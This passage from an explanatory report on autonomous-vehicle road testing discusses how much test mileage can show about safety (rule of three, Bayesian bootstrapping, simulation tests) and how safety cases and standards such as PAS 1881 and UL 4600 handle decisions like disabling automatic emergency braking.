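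The agency upgraded the investigation in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, which Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* describes as a required step before a possible recall. The investigation was still open in July, when NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency has expressed concerns but has so far not concluded that FSD has a safety defect.

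Some crashes in cars with FSD are the driver's fault rather than the software's. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reports one in which the driver had overridden the software. To learn from customer testing, a company therefore needs good records of who or what was in control. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing crashes with FSD consistently, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting. These limitations also weaken the case for customer testing, since a large fleet is much less useful if the company can't reliably find its crashes.

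Tesla was also slow to act on the fatal crash of November 2023. It did not report the crash to the regulator until 27 June 2024, and it began developing an improved visibility check the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the new check might have affected three of the nine crashes. When the regulator upgraded its investigation in March 2026, it still didn't know when Tesla had sent out the update or which cars had it.

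## How much test driving supports the next stage

Companies often cite their mileage when they want to test with more exposure or less supervision. Miles without serious harm are evidence of safety, but deaths are so rare in ordinary driving that even a dangerous car will usually travel many miles without causing one.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same small probability p of causing a death in every mile, and the miles are independent of each other. The probability that it drives n miles without causing a death is

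(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

A developer whose cars have killed nobody can ask how large p could be before that record became surprising. If "surprising" means a probability of 5%, then e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20, which is about 3. The 95% upper bound on p is therefore

p ≈ 3/n.

If a test covers n miles without a death, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/n deaths per mile. The 6,000 driverless miles that Aurora cited in 2025 therefore rule out only a rate worse than one death every 2,000 miles.

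Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, applied the same reasoning to human drivers. The US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a developer would need about 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without a death to match it. The exact rate matters little, since at 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles the answer would be 250 million. Four days after the Tempe crash, Smith quoted RAND's estimate to a mailing list of safety engineers in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (2018), writing that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles.

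Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. In a RAND statement quoted by Fortune (2016), Paddock said that even 10 million miles would not allow statistical conclusions about safety. For deaths, this is consistent with the rule of three, by which 10 million miles without a death puts the upper bound on the death rate at about 27 times the human rate.

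The test is also hard for a good system to pass. A car twice as safe as the average human driver would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A developer could accept 50% confidence, which requires only 67 million miles according to the blog Driverless Future, but a car no safer than a human driver would then pass half the time. The blog also correctly objects that RAND counted deaths rather than fatal crashes, some of which kill several people, but correcting for this changes the mileage by less than 10%.

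Showing that a car is better than human drivers takes much more driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports RAND's estimate that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles, but criticizes such estimates for using a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, RAND used the binomial distribution to calculate the 275 million miles, so the criticism doesn't apply to that figure.

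### Repeating one route

The calculation assumes that past miles resemble future ones, and Uber's testing in Tempe shows how badly this can fail. Uber's fleet had driven its test route there about 50,000 times before the crash. If every trip covered the full 11.2-mile loop, the fleet had driven 560,000 miles without a death. That gives an upper bound of 5.4 deaths per million miles, almost 500 times the human rate. An average human driver would have had only a 0.6% chance of killing anyone over the same distance, so Uber's clean record was almost no evidence of whether its cars were safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

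The laps also resembled each other, as they did on Uber's later loop in Pittsburgh, so they revealed little about other roads. Even on the same route, a danger can be too rare to appear during testing. If, once every 100,000 laps on average, a pedestrian crosses in a way the software can't handle, there is a 61% chance that this won't happen in 50,000 laps. The NTSB found no pedestrian deaths or injuries in ten years of crash records for that stretch of road, so those records didn't reveal the danger either.

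Jaywalking wasn't rare, and the fleet had probably passed many jaywalkers safely because the timing was harmless or the driver took over. A count of laps without harm treats all of these as successes. A design review would have shown much sooner that the software did not assign jaywalkers the goal of crossing.

### Supervised miles and software updates

Supervised miles measure the risk of the car and the safety driver together. If safety drivers prevent nine in ten of the deaths that the software would otherwise cause, 275 million supervised miles without a death support an upper bound of ten times the death rate of human drivers for the software alone. If they prevent 99 in 100, the bound is 100 times the human rate. A company with better safety drivers will have a better record even if its software is no safer. Counterfactual simulation can estimate what the drivers prevented, but it adds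 its own errors.

A software update causes a similar difficulty, because a different controller drove the old miles. If every release resets the count to zero, a company that updates its cars each month will never collect enough evidence, but never resetting it would mean counting earlier versions' miles as evidence that a version with a new fault is safe.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, propose giving old evidence partial weight. In their example, a car has driven in a city in winter, and an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then replace only about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because the assessor's 90% confidence limits how much it can contribute.

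The software stays the same in that example, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to both software and conditions for future work. Earlier test driving could count for less after a software update than after a change of season, because weather statistics can show that summer has fewer hazards, but retraining a neural network can change its behaviour in situations that nobody thought to check.

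### Conservative Bayesian inference

The rule of three doesn't use anything the developer knew before the test. Zhao, Robu and colleagues point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that using this knowledge could help substantially if the car's design gives strong reasons to expect safety.

Bayesian inference combines this prior knowledge with the test results. Normally, the assessor has to specify a probability for every possible failure rate, which is hard to justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is below this limit", and the calculation uses the least favourable probabilities consistent with that statement.

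Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, give an example of how much prior confidence can reduce the test driving needed. If an assessor starts with 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than the target of about one death per 100 million miles, the mileage needed for 95% confidence falls from 275 million to 69 million. The odds in the car's favour start at 9 to 1, and the test only has to raise them to 19 to 1. But RAND's fleet of 100 cars would still need about three years to drive that far, and few developers could justify such a strong prior for a new system.

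### Bootstrapping from small tests

A developer doesn't need to prove that the car will be safe for its whole life before letting it drive for another month. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) made this argument for new aircraft. A regulator could require confidence in the first six months of operation, when few of the aircraft are flying, and then use that experience to assess the next six months.

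Bishop and colleagues work out the mathematics for self-driving cars. They call an event that the developer wants to avoid a mishap, which could mean a death, any accident or a dangerous near miss. Let q be the unknown probability of a mishap in each unit of driving, such as a kilometre, and f(q) the assessor's prior beliefs about q. After T_past units without a mishap, the probability of another T_fut units without one is

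R = ∫ (1 − q)^(T_past + T_fut) f(q) dq / ∫ (1 − q)^(T_past) f(q) dq.

In the simplest case, the assessor gives a probability P that the system has no dangerous faults, so that q = 0. If it does have faults, let s be the probability that it would still have got through the past driving without a mishap. Let k be the amount of future driving divided by the amount of past driving. The formula becomes

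R = (P + (1 − P)s^(1+k)) / (P + (1 − P)s).

The assessor doesn't know s, so the method uses whichever value makes R smallest.

Suppose P is 80% and one car has driven for a month without a mishap. The developer wants to know whether three cars can drive for the next month, so k = 3. If a faulty system would have had only a 10% chance of a clean first month, the clean month is strong evidence against faults, and R is 98%. If it would have had a 95% chance, the system is only slightly dangerous, and R is 97%. The worst case lies in between, at s = 61%:

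R = (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.61⁴) / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.61) ≈ 0.90.

So the probability of a mishap in the next three car-months is at most about 10%. If the developer accepts that risk, the fleet can grow as follows:

| Month | Cars | Total driving without a mishap (car-months) | Further driving supported (car-months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

After the third month, the nine cars could continue for a little over four months. If the developer keeps adding cars, the fleet uses up the supported driving sooner. With k = 3, a year of driving by a fleet of constant size supports three more years, but a year in which the fleet grew steadily from zero supports only one more year of growth at the same pace.

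No real self-driving car has a zero probability of a mishap, so Bishop and colleagues treat the formula as an approximation for early testing. If the assessor is 80% confident that accidents happen no more than once per 100 million km, and each car drives 10,000 km a month, the approximation is acceptable for the first 100 car-months.

### How much rests on the prior

Small steps need much less prior confidence than large ones. The table shows the P that Bishop and colleagues calculate for each step:

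| Next step, as a multiple of past driving | P needed for a 90% chance of no mishap | P needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89% | 95% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% |

In the top row, the developer gains almost nothing from past driving, because confidence is nearly the same at the end as at the start. A cautious developer would expand by a fraction of the distance already driven instead of tripling it.

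The main objection is that nobody knows the right value of P. If the developer in the example should have started with 50% instead of 80%, the worst-case risk of tripling the distance would be about 30%, not 10%. Expensive development and checking don't guarantee a high P. Bishop and colleagues mention that the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

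The early updates are also likely to be favourable even if the car is dangerous. A system that kills people at 100 times the human rate would have about a 92% chance of completing the 13 car-months in the table without a death. The formula allows for this by assuming the worst value of s, but it can't correct an inflated P. It also doesn't support the first month of driving, because with no past driving, an 80% prior leaves a worst-case mishap risk of 20%. The developer therefore needs other safeguards from the start.

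A 10% risk may be reasonable for a minor collision, but not for a death. P would have to be 98% to give a 99% chance of no mishap when tripling the distance. Bootstrapping is therefore more useful for controlling the risk of minor accidents than for showing that a car won't kill anyone.

The method also assumes that conditions stay the same. If a company moves from quiet streets to a city centre, or releases new software, T_past no longer describes the system the company is about to test. Bishop and colleagues think their model fits vehicles in restricted places, such as mines, better than cars sold to the public.

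An assessor who tries to use a crude failure log conservatively can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. In their example, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two missed hazards, but a crude log would record only four failures. A developer who limits a safety function to reduce false alarms should therefore log the two kinds of error separately.

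### Less severe events

Developers can learn faster from events that happen more often than deaths. Bishop and colleagues distinguish lagging indicators, such as accidents, from leading indicators, which help predict how safe a vehicle will be. Leading indicators include near misses, disengagements, and features of the design and development process. Minor crashes can also serve as leading indicators of deaths.

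The rule of three shows how much time this could save. The injury rate below comes from the 2013 US figures in Fortune. The crash rate is for human drivers in Michigan and comes from *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
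| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Injury | 76 | 3.9 million |
| Crash | 300 | 1 million |

Waymo's supervised cars drove 6.1 million miles in 2019, so a large developer can reach the lower two figures within a year. Those figures are hard to convert into a risk of death, because a system may have few minor crashes and still make rare errors that kill people.

In most of the earlier crashes involving Uber's test cars, another vehicle had rear-ended the test car, and in none had the test car hit a pedestrian. Anyone who used these crashes as a leading indicator would have focused on the risk of being rear-ended. It would have been more useful to count how often the software failed to predict that a jaywalker would keep walking, because that error could lead directly to a death.

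### Scenario tests weighted by frequency

Developers can also test dangerous situations directly, and then allow for how often each one occurs:

crash rate = sum over all situations of (encounters per mile × probability of a crash per encounter).

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once every 10,000 miles. If the car passes 3,000 realistic tests of this situation, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one crash per 1,000 encounters, or one per 10 million miles. On the road, the car would have to drive about 30 million miles to encounter the situation 3,000 times. *CUBICS* (2026) similarly estimates a separate failure probability for each situation and updates confidence as evidence accumulates.

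This approach requires far less test driving, but the sum covers only situations that someone has listed. It also depends on realistic tests and accurate frequencies. If pedestrians step out ten times as often as the developer believes, the true bound for that situation is ten times as high.

### The Michigan assessment

A University of Michigan team has developed a two-part test that outside assessors can use to look for unlisted situations too. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*.

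The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving test. It checks 14 skills, such as responding to a vehicle that cuts in, and includes more cases at the dangerous end of what human drivers can handle. The car attempts each case three times and fails the skill if it collides even once.

The Driving Intelligence Test puts the car in continuous simulated traffic, where other drivers sometimes overlook a nearby vehicle. The researchers adjusted these errors until the simulated human drivers crashed at a realistic rate, 2.93 times per million miles compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash data. They then made dangerous manoeuvres near the test car much more common and corrected for this in the results:

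crash probability ≈ (1/n) × Σ wᵢcᵢ, where wᵢ = P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ).

Here n is the number of runs, and cᵢ is 1 if run i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. P(xᵢ) is the probability of that run's events in normal traffic, and Q(xᵢ) is their probability in the test. If a dangerous cut-in happens in 1 of 10,000 normal runs but 1 of 10 test runs, each crash it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash. This weighting lets the developer see far more crashes without overestimating how common they are in normal traffic.

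The team applied both tests to Autoware, the open-source driving system that Tran and colleagues also studied, and it passed on 6 of the 14 skills. (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, gives the number as six in one place and eight in another.) Autoware had no collisions with pedestrians at a crosswalk, but it collided in 79% of the runs where someone crossed elsewhere.

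In about 3,500 laps of simulated traffic, Autoware's estimated crash rate was one crash every 332 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also revealed that the car could get stuck in a roundabout when another vehicle was in a particular position, a fault that Autoware's developers then fixed. Testing a list of standard scenarios could easily have missed it.

The crash rate doesn't predict how Autoware would perform on a real road. The researchers gave it the exact positions of other road users, so the result excludes perception errors. They simulated only daytime driving in good weather with a 30 mph limit. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that it is still hard to simulate human behaviour realistically over long periods. But these weaknesses are unlikely to account for a thousandfold difference. Showing that a car is dangerous takes far less testing than showing that it is safe,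 and this result is a good reason not to let this version drive unsupervised.

On a test track, a Tesla running Full Self-Driving passed all ten cases tried, with robotic dummies standing in for a car and a child. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a car that fails a quarter of such cases would still pass ten in a row about 6% of the time.

The team also tested Autoware in a real car, which drove on the empty track while responding to simulated traffic. In one run, a virtual car went through a red light, and Autoware braked but still hit it. Nobody was in danger, so the researchers could let the controller make the mistake without intervening. Developers can use such a set-up to observe a controller with its safety functions off before they consider doing so in traffic.

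### Crash rates of driverless services

Once a company runs a driverless service, it can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers without estimating what a safety driver prevented, but the comparison still needs many miles. Tesla's 3.11 million driverless miles without a reported injury fall slightly short of the 3.9 million in the table. An average human driver would have about a 9% chance of covering 3.11 million miles without an injury. The comparison may also favour Tesla, because the human rate includes driving on fast roads, which its driverless cars mostly avoid.

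A good driverless record can't justify an earlier test in hindsight. The developer didn't have that record when it decided to expose the public to the test, and the software behind it may have improved because of what went wrong during the test. The record also can't show whether the developer needed to switch off a safety function to achieve it.

Successful companies are a biased sample as well. Suppose ten companies each run a test with a 10% chance of killing someone. On average, nine will kill nobody, and those nine are the most likely to go on to run a driverless service and publish its crash rate, even though all ten took the same risk. If Herzberg had crossed the road a few seconds later, Uber's record on the Tempe route would have stayed free of deaths, with the same software and distracted driver.

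## Safety cases for testing

A prototype has no driving record before its first mile on a public road, so the developer has to justify the test by argument. Developers usually do this with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A safety case can also cover a single decision, such as switching off automatic emergency braking (AEB).

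### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and the reasoning that connects them. The developer breaks the main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. For example, one claim might be that the safety driver can stop the car in time, and the evidence might be 300 successful drills on a closed course. The developer then has to explain why those drills predict what the driver will do in traffic.

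Zenzic's *Safety Case Framework* (2021), a guide for people who review British trials, describes a common way to draw such an argument. The main goal is at the top of a diagram, with smaller goals branching out below it and the evidence at the bottom. According to the guide, a safety case without the argument is a mass of information in which nobody can find the gaps.

The reasoning in a safety case usually makes the conclusion more likely without proving it. Wagner and Carlan call an argument valid if its premises, when true, give enough confidence in the conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. A safety case can therefore be valid but unsound. For example, "An attentive driver can stop this car, and our drivers are attentive" is a valid argument for relying on the driver, but it is unsound if the driver is watching television.

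Safety engineers call a specific doubt that would weaken the argument a defeater. It can work in several ways:

- It can contradict the claim. Perhaps some drivers reacted too late in night-time drills.
- It can discredit the evidence. Perhaps the drivers knew that a failure was coming.
- It can break the link between them. Perhaps all the drills took place in the first hour of a shift, but tests last for three.

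A careful author writes each doubt next to the claim it could undermine, then answers the doubt, changes the test, or has a named person accept the remaining risk.

### Testing and deployment need different arguments

The developer of a driverless car has to argue that the finished car itself is safe enough, but expects a prototype to fail and has to argue that other safeguards will contain the failures. As Koopman and Osyk pointed out, the argument for a prototype includes showing that a human supervisor can handle the particular failures the developer expects.

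Zenzic's guide splits the case for a trial into three parts. The system safety case covers the vehicle and its software, the operational safety case covers the route, the safety driver and other road users, and the security case covers deliberate interference. Early trials depend mainly on the operational part, because it takes a lot of testing to get good evidence about the system. A developer can reuse a system safety case for other trials in the same operational design domain (ODD), but needs a new operational case for each trial.

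Most of the argument in a safety case for testing depends on the safety driver, so a developer who moves to deployment can't simply delete the driver from the old case. For deployment, HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), which makes recommendations to the UK transport department about low-speed driverless vehicles, proposes one report from the manufacturer on the vehicle and another from the operator on the place where it will run. Under its proposals, an operator could not test a vehicle only in Greenwich and Coventry and then run it in Milton Keynes.

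### A worked case for switching off AEB

Suppose a developer plans to drive 20,000 miles on 30 mph city streets with a safety driver in each car, and claims that it is acceptable to test the vehicle with its production automatic emergency braking (AEB) switched off. This claim breaks down into seven subclaims.

| Subclaim | Evidence needed | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The test requires the change | Counts of spoiled runs, and failed attempts to make the two systems work together | A rule for ranking brake commands would solve the problem |
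| The developer knows which hazards the AEB covered | Track tests of this car's AEB with pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles | The AEB also covers controller errors that nobody has listed |
| A replacement covers those hazards equally well | Tests of the replacement in the same situations | The "replacement" was already in the car |
| The replacement is independent | Separate sensors, and tests with deliberate perception errors | It relies on the controller's list of objects |
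| Exposure is limited | Caps on miles, speed and roads, enforced by software | The controller fails more often than expected |
| Monitoring would reveal a false assumption | Gaze cameras, and a record of when the AEB would have braked | Nobody reviews the recordings |
| Testing will stop in time | Written stop conditions, and a named person with authority to apply them | Managers explain away a bad result |

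Showing that a test requires switching off automatic emergency braking (AEB) is harder than it looks. If the AEB raises one false alarm every 1,000 miles, it will interrupt a 20,000-mile test about 20 times. At an average of 15 mph, the test takes about 1,300 hours, so losing a minute to each interruption uses about 0.025% of the driving time. The developer has a better argument if the interruptions fall on the situations it wants to study, but simulation can often reconstruct what the controller would have done in the second or so after the AEB acts. Incompatible hardware is a stronger reason, but it justifies switching the AEB off only until engineers can fix the problem, which took Uber and Volvo less than nine months.

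To compare automatic emergency braking (AEB) with the safety driver who replaces it, suppose the controller makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles and the driver fails to correct 5% of these errors. Over 20,000 miles, the developer should expect two errors and 0.1 collisions, or roughly a 10% chance of a collision. If AEB would prevent 80% of the collisions that the driver would not, leaving it on reduces the expected number to 0.02. These figures are invented, but a real safety case needs estimates of the same quantities.

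Treating the safety driver as the replacement for the AEB counts the same safeguard twice, because the driver was already supervising the car with the AEB on, and both figures above include that protection. A replacement would have to prevent 80% of the collisions that the driver would otherwise miss, for example by cutting the driver's misses from 5% to 1%. About 300 surprise drills without a miss would support the 1% figure. The NTSB found that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

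The driver also needs enough time. *Assuring the safety of automated vehicle trials and testing* (Fowler, 2020), the first edition of the British specification PAS 1881, requires evidence that a safety driver can diagnose a problem and respond safely in the time available. For example, an automated driving system that normally brakes at 3 m/s² would start braking 30 metres from a stationary pedestrian when travelling at 30 mph. If it doesn't, the driver can still stop in 10 metres by braking hard at 9 m/s², which leaves 1.5 seconds to notice the failure and press the pedal. The developer should measure how often drivers take longer than that, because an average response time would hide the slow responses that cause collisions.

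The automated driving system's (ADS) own emergency braking is not an independent safeguard if it uses the same perception software as the controller. A safety driver is independent of that software, but the factory automatic emergency braking (AEB) keeps working when the driver looks away. So would an added radar-based braking system, but a developer who can install one and make it work with the ADS could probably make the factory AEB work too.

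The developer could instead turn the AEB off and drive fewer miles. The expected number of collisions is 0.02 for either 4,000 miles with the AEB off or 20,000 miles with it on, so keeping the total risk the same would mean giving up four-fifths of the test. That would lose far more data than 20 interruptions would.

For monitoring, the developer could leave the AEB running but disconnect it from the brakes, if the carmaker can enable this. The AEB would then record when it would have braked. If it would have responded to a real hazard well before the driver did, that counts against the claim that the replacement is equally good, even if nobody was hurt.

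BSI (2022), the British standards body, uses the term "abort criteria" for conditions that require the operator to end automated driving or not to start it. Suppose the developer agrees to suspend the test if the controller makes three dangerous errors within the first 4,000 miles. If errors occur once every 10,000 miles, there is only a 0.8% chance of stopping the test unnecessarily. If they occur ten times as often, there is still a 24% chance that the rule will not stop the test. The developer should therefore also stop after any single error that the driver corrects only just in time.

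With these numbers, the argument for disabling the AEB fails because the need is weak and nothing replaces the braking it would have provided. The argument could succeed on a closed course with no outsiders present, or for a short, slow test in which the AEB and the learned controller conflict and another independent layer can stop the car.

### The same case with a one-second delay

If the developer keeps the AEB on but delays its braking by one second, the remaining protection depends heavily on speed. The table assumes that the AEB normally brakes at 9 m/s² when a collision with a stationary pedestrian is 1.5 seconds away, that full braking starts instantly, and that neither the controller nor the safety driver brakes.

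| Speed of the car | Impact speed, AEB without delay | Impact speed, AEB delayed by one second | Impact speed, AEB off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | No impact | No impact, with almost no margin | 20 mph |
| 30 mph | No impact | 17 mph | 30 mph |
| 45 mph | No impact | 33 mph | 45 mph |

If a developer proposes delaying a safety function instead of disabling it, the evidence of need is how long false alarms last rather than how many occur. The developer can't justify a one-second delay if most false alarms disappear within 0.3 seconds or last longer than a second.

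The developer no longer has to replace the whole function, only the braking lost during the one-second delay. A safety driver probably can't replace it, since a second is barely enough time to react. Light braking during the delay would make up for part of the loss, and keeping the car below 20 mph would make up for nearly all of it. In this example, the speed limit is better evidence of safety than any amount of driver training.

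The delayed AEB keeps its own sensors, so its independence from the controller is easier to defend. But the delay is new software, and a fault in it could block braking altogether. The modified AEB is also no longer the product that passed the carmaker's tests, so the developer has to repeat them. Switching the AEB off is simpler to test, because it is easy to confirm that a function is off.

Monitoring is more direct when the AEB is delayed than when it is off. The developer can log every intervention that the delay held back and check the video to see whether the hazard was real. One useful stop condition would be a real hazard that is still in the car's path when the one-second delay ends. The developer can also shorten the delay in steps, as Uber did, whereas a test with the AEB off has no intermediate settings.

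The delayed version is therefore defensible at 20 mph if the developer allows some margin for slow brakes and can show that the false alarms are brief. At 45 mph, it needs almost as much extra protection as a test with no AEB.

### What the published frameworks require

UL 4600, the best-known standard for safety cases in this field, is poorly suited to this example. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), assumes that the vehicle operates without human supervision, and it doesn't cover drivers' vigilance or how much risk they prevent or create by supervising. A developer can use UL 4600 to organise the evidence about the automated driving system (ADS), but not to show that a safety driver can take over from the automatic emergency braking (AEB).

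SAE's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* covers the training of test drivers, but not how companies should collect and keep data on the drivers' performance. A safety case needs those data to show that the training worked.

PAS 1881 fits supervised testing best. The first edition requires a safety justification for any modification to the vehicle, assurance that someone can always override the ADS, and an explanation of how the company manages drivers' complacency, distraction and fatigue. Risks must be as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that a developer may omit a safeguard only if the money, time and effort required are grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A developer would struggle to justify omitting an AEB that already comes with the car and rarely interrupts anything.

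Fowler requires the safety case for a system that uses machine learning to demonstrate that the system's decisions are "reliable and safe". Few developers could show this for a prototype controller, because they are still testing it to find its failures. The specification allows for this difficulty by making its requirements proportionate to the risk, so in practice reviewers have to decide how much reliability a supervised prototype needs.

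BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026), the current edition, applies only when someone inside the vehicle monitors it continuously and can intervene immediately. It also covers whether the override controls are dependable enough to count as a safeguard. ISHN's *BSI Makes PAS 1881:2026 Update Draft Available for Public Consultation* (2025) lists modifications to the base vehicle among the draft's main changes. Disabling a factory AEB is presumably one such modification.

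| | Role in testing | Who reviews the case | What happens after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Covers the ADS, but not its human supervisor | An independent assessor, who may be an employee | The developer analyses how the change affects the case |
| PAS 1881 | Sets requirements for supervised trials | Bodies such as road authorities, landowners and insurers may ask to see it | The case states what triggers an update, such as new software or a near miss |
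| Zenzic's guide | Explains how to review trials of all kinds, including driverless ones | Test sites and other interested bodies, which accept the case but don't certify it | The developer updates it for new hazards or a change in the trial's scope |

The companies' own frameworks concentrate on release. At both Aurora and Waymo, as described earlier, an internal board makes the final decision.

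Uber's self-driving unit published a safety case framework after the Tempe crash. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that Beuse, the unit's head of safety, described a defensible safety case as a continuing process rather than a declaration that the car has passed a test.

That view matters most when a company changes its operations rather than its software. When Uber removed the second person from its cars in 2017, it left the software unchanged but weakened any argument that depended on the driver watching the road. Wagner and Carlan propose linking each claim to the documents and data behind it, so that a change automatically flags the claims it affects. In the worked example, replacing a two-person crew with one driver should reopen the subclaims about replacement, exposure and monitoring.

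### Objections to safety cases

A developer trying to show that a test is acceptable will tend to look for evidence that it is. In the worked example, the developer might report that the driver corrects 95% of dangerous errors without checking how many of the remaining 5% the AEB would have caught. Both figures would be accurate, but the developer would still be wrong to conclude that the test is acceptable.

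Independent assessment is the standard reply, but its value depends on the assessor's role. Koopman, a principal contributor to UL 4600, explained in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* that under the first edition the assessor mainly audited whether the case was complete and traceable, while the second edition gave the assessor a more substantive role. The assessor may still work for the developer, though Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside firm. Under Zenzic's guide, reviewers should be independent where practicable, but they need only do a high-level check and may not be experts in the technology. An assessor could approve the paperwork in the worked example without noticing the double counting. It would be better to ask at least one expert to try to defeat the argument.

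A neat diagram can also hide weak data, since a box labelled "driver response tests" looks the same whether it stands for ten drills or 3,000. If the developer is 95% confident in each of the seven subclaims and they are independent, it should be only about 70% confident that all seven are true. Listing and quantifying the doubts shows how they accumulate, but only if the author includes the doubts that matter.

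Performance indicators can reveal some of the doubts that the safety case's author missed. Wagner and Carlan distinguish them from evidence, which a developer normally gathers before a decision to support a claim. An indicator is meant to detect when the claim may be false. For example, if the safety case assumes that drivers look away for less than two seconds at a time, a gaze camera can test this on every trip. A violation should trigger a response, which could include grounding the fleet.

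HORIBA MIRA recommends recording failures even when they cause no harm. If a test car fails to detect a pedestrian who never enters its path, the developer should treat the failure as a near miss. But such records are useless if nobody acts on them. Uber, for example, recorded videos of its drivers but rarely reviewed them.

Outsiders often see only the outline of a company's argument. From it they can learn what the company thinks it has to prove, but not whether it has proved it. UL 4600 doesn't require a developer to publish its safety case, and a company may not even announce that it conforms. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that when the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room".

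Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some details private, such as trade secrets and security, but those reasons hardly apply to the number of drills a company ran, the share of drills its drivers failed, or the conditions under which it would stop a test. Publishing this information would let outsiders check the most important claims without seeing any source code.

A well-organised safety case doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Wagner and Carlan list benefits such as tracking hazards and communicating the remaining risk, but their employer, Edge Case Research, works with developers on safety cases. Zenzic's guide draws on three industry workshops and its authors' experience of trials. Such professional judgement is a reason to expect safety cases to help, but it doesn't measure the effect. A direct test could give two groups of reviewers the same flawed test plan, with a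 structured safety case for one group and the raw documents for the other, and compare how many flaws each group found.

### Koopman's objection to net harm

Even a sound safety case needs a definition of "acceptable". A common one is that automated cars should cause less total harm than human drivers. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, accept that this is necessary but argue that it isn't enough, because deaths are too rare to measure total harm accurately early on, and because the total ignores who is harmed and why.

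Koopman and Widen give a hypothetical example in which automated cars have a death rate 10% below the average for human drivers, but the whole improvement comes from automatic emergency braking (AEB), which many older cars lack. A person driving the same car with AEB would be safer than the computer. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy, because the AEB hides the harm that the computer adds. They cite an analysis in which early adopters of one automation feature had an estimated crash rate 11% higher with the feature on than with it off.

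The fair comparison for a test is a human driving the same car on the same roads with automatic emergency braking (AEB) on. A new prototype with its AEB off might still be safer than an average 12-year-old car, but it would expose the people around it to unnecessary risk.

Koopman and Widen also object to moving risk from one group to another. If automated cars halved the number of deaths but every victim was a child getting on or off a school bus, few people would accept the result. Testing can shift risk from future road users to present ones, who face more danger so that later cars will be safer.

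Calculations of net harm can justify almost any test of this sort. Suppose a developer believes that its cars will eventually save 1,000 lives a year, and that switching off automatic emergency braking will bring their launch forward by one day. Launching a day earlier would save about 2.7 lives, so the calculation would justify a test that the developer expected to kill two pedestrians. The developer would be accepting actual deaths in exchange for a benefit that depends on its own forecast of its success.

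The main counterargument is that if a car is already safer than human drivers, every month of delay leaves more people to die in ordinary crashes. Koopman notes in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that some proponents of the technology regard deployment as a moral imperative for this reason. The argument has some force for a finished car with a long record, but much less for a prototype with its automatic emergency braking (AEB) off, because the developer doesn't yet know that the car is safer and can usually collect most of the same data with the AEB on.

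A safety case should estimate the change in risk separately for each group of people. A test fleet that disables automatic emergency braking might avoid five minor rear-end collisions caused by false alarms but kill one pedestrian, which would look like an improvement if only the number of crashes were considered.

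## Permits, reporting and the consent of other road users

A safety case protects the public better if someone outside the company can reject it. In much of the United States, a company can begin a supervised road test without outside review of its plan. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended requiring such review, but it cannot enforce its recommendations.

### The NTSB's recommendations

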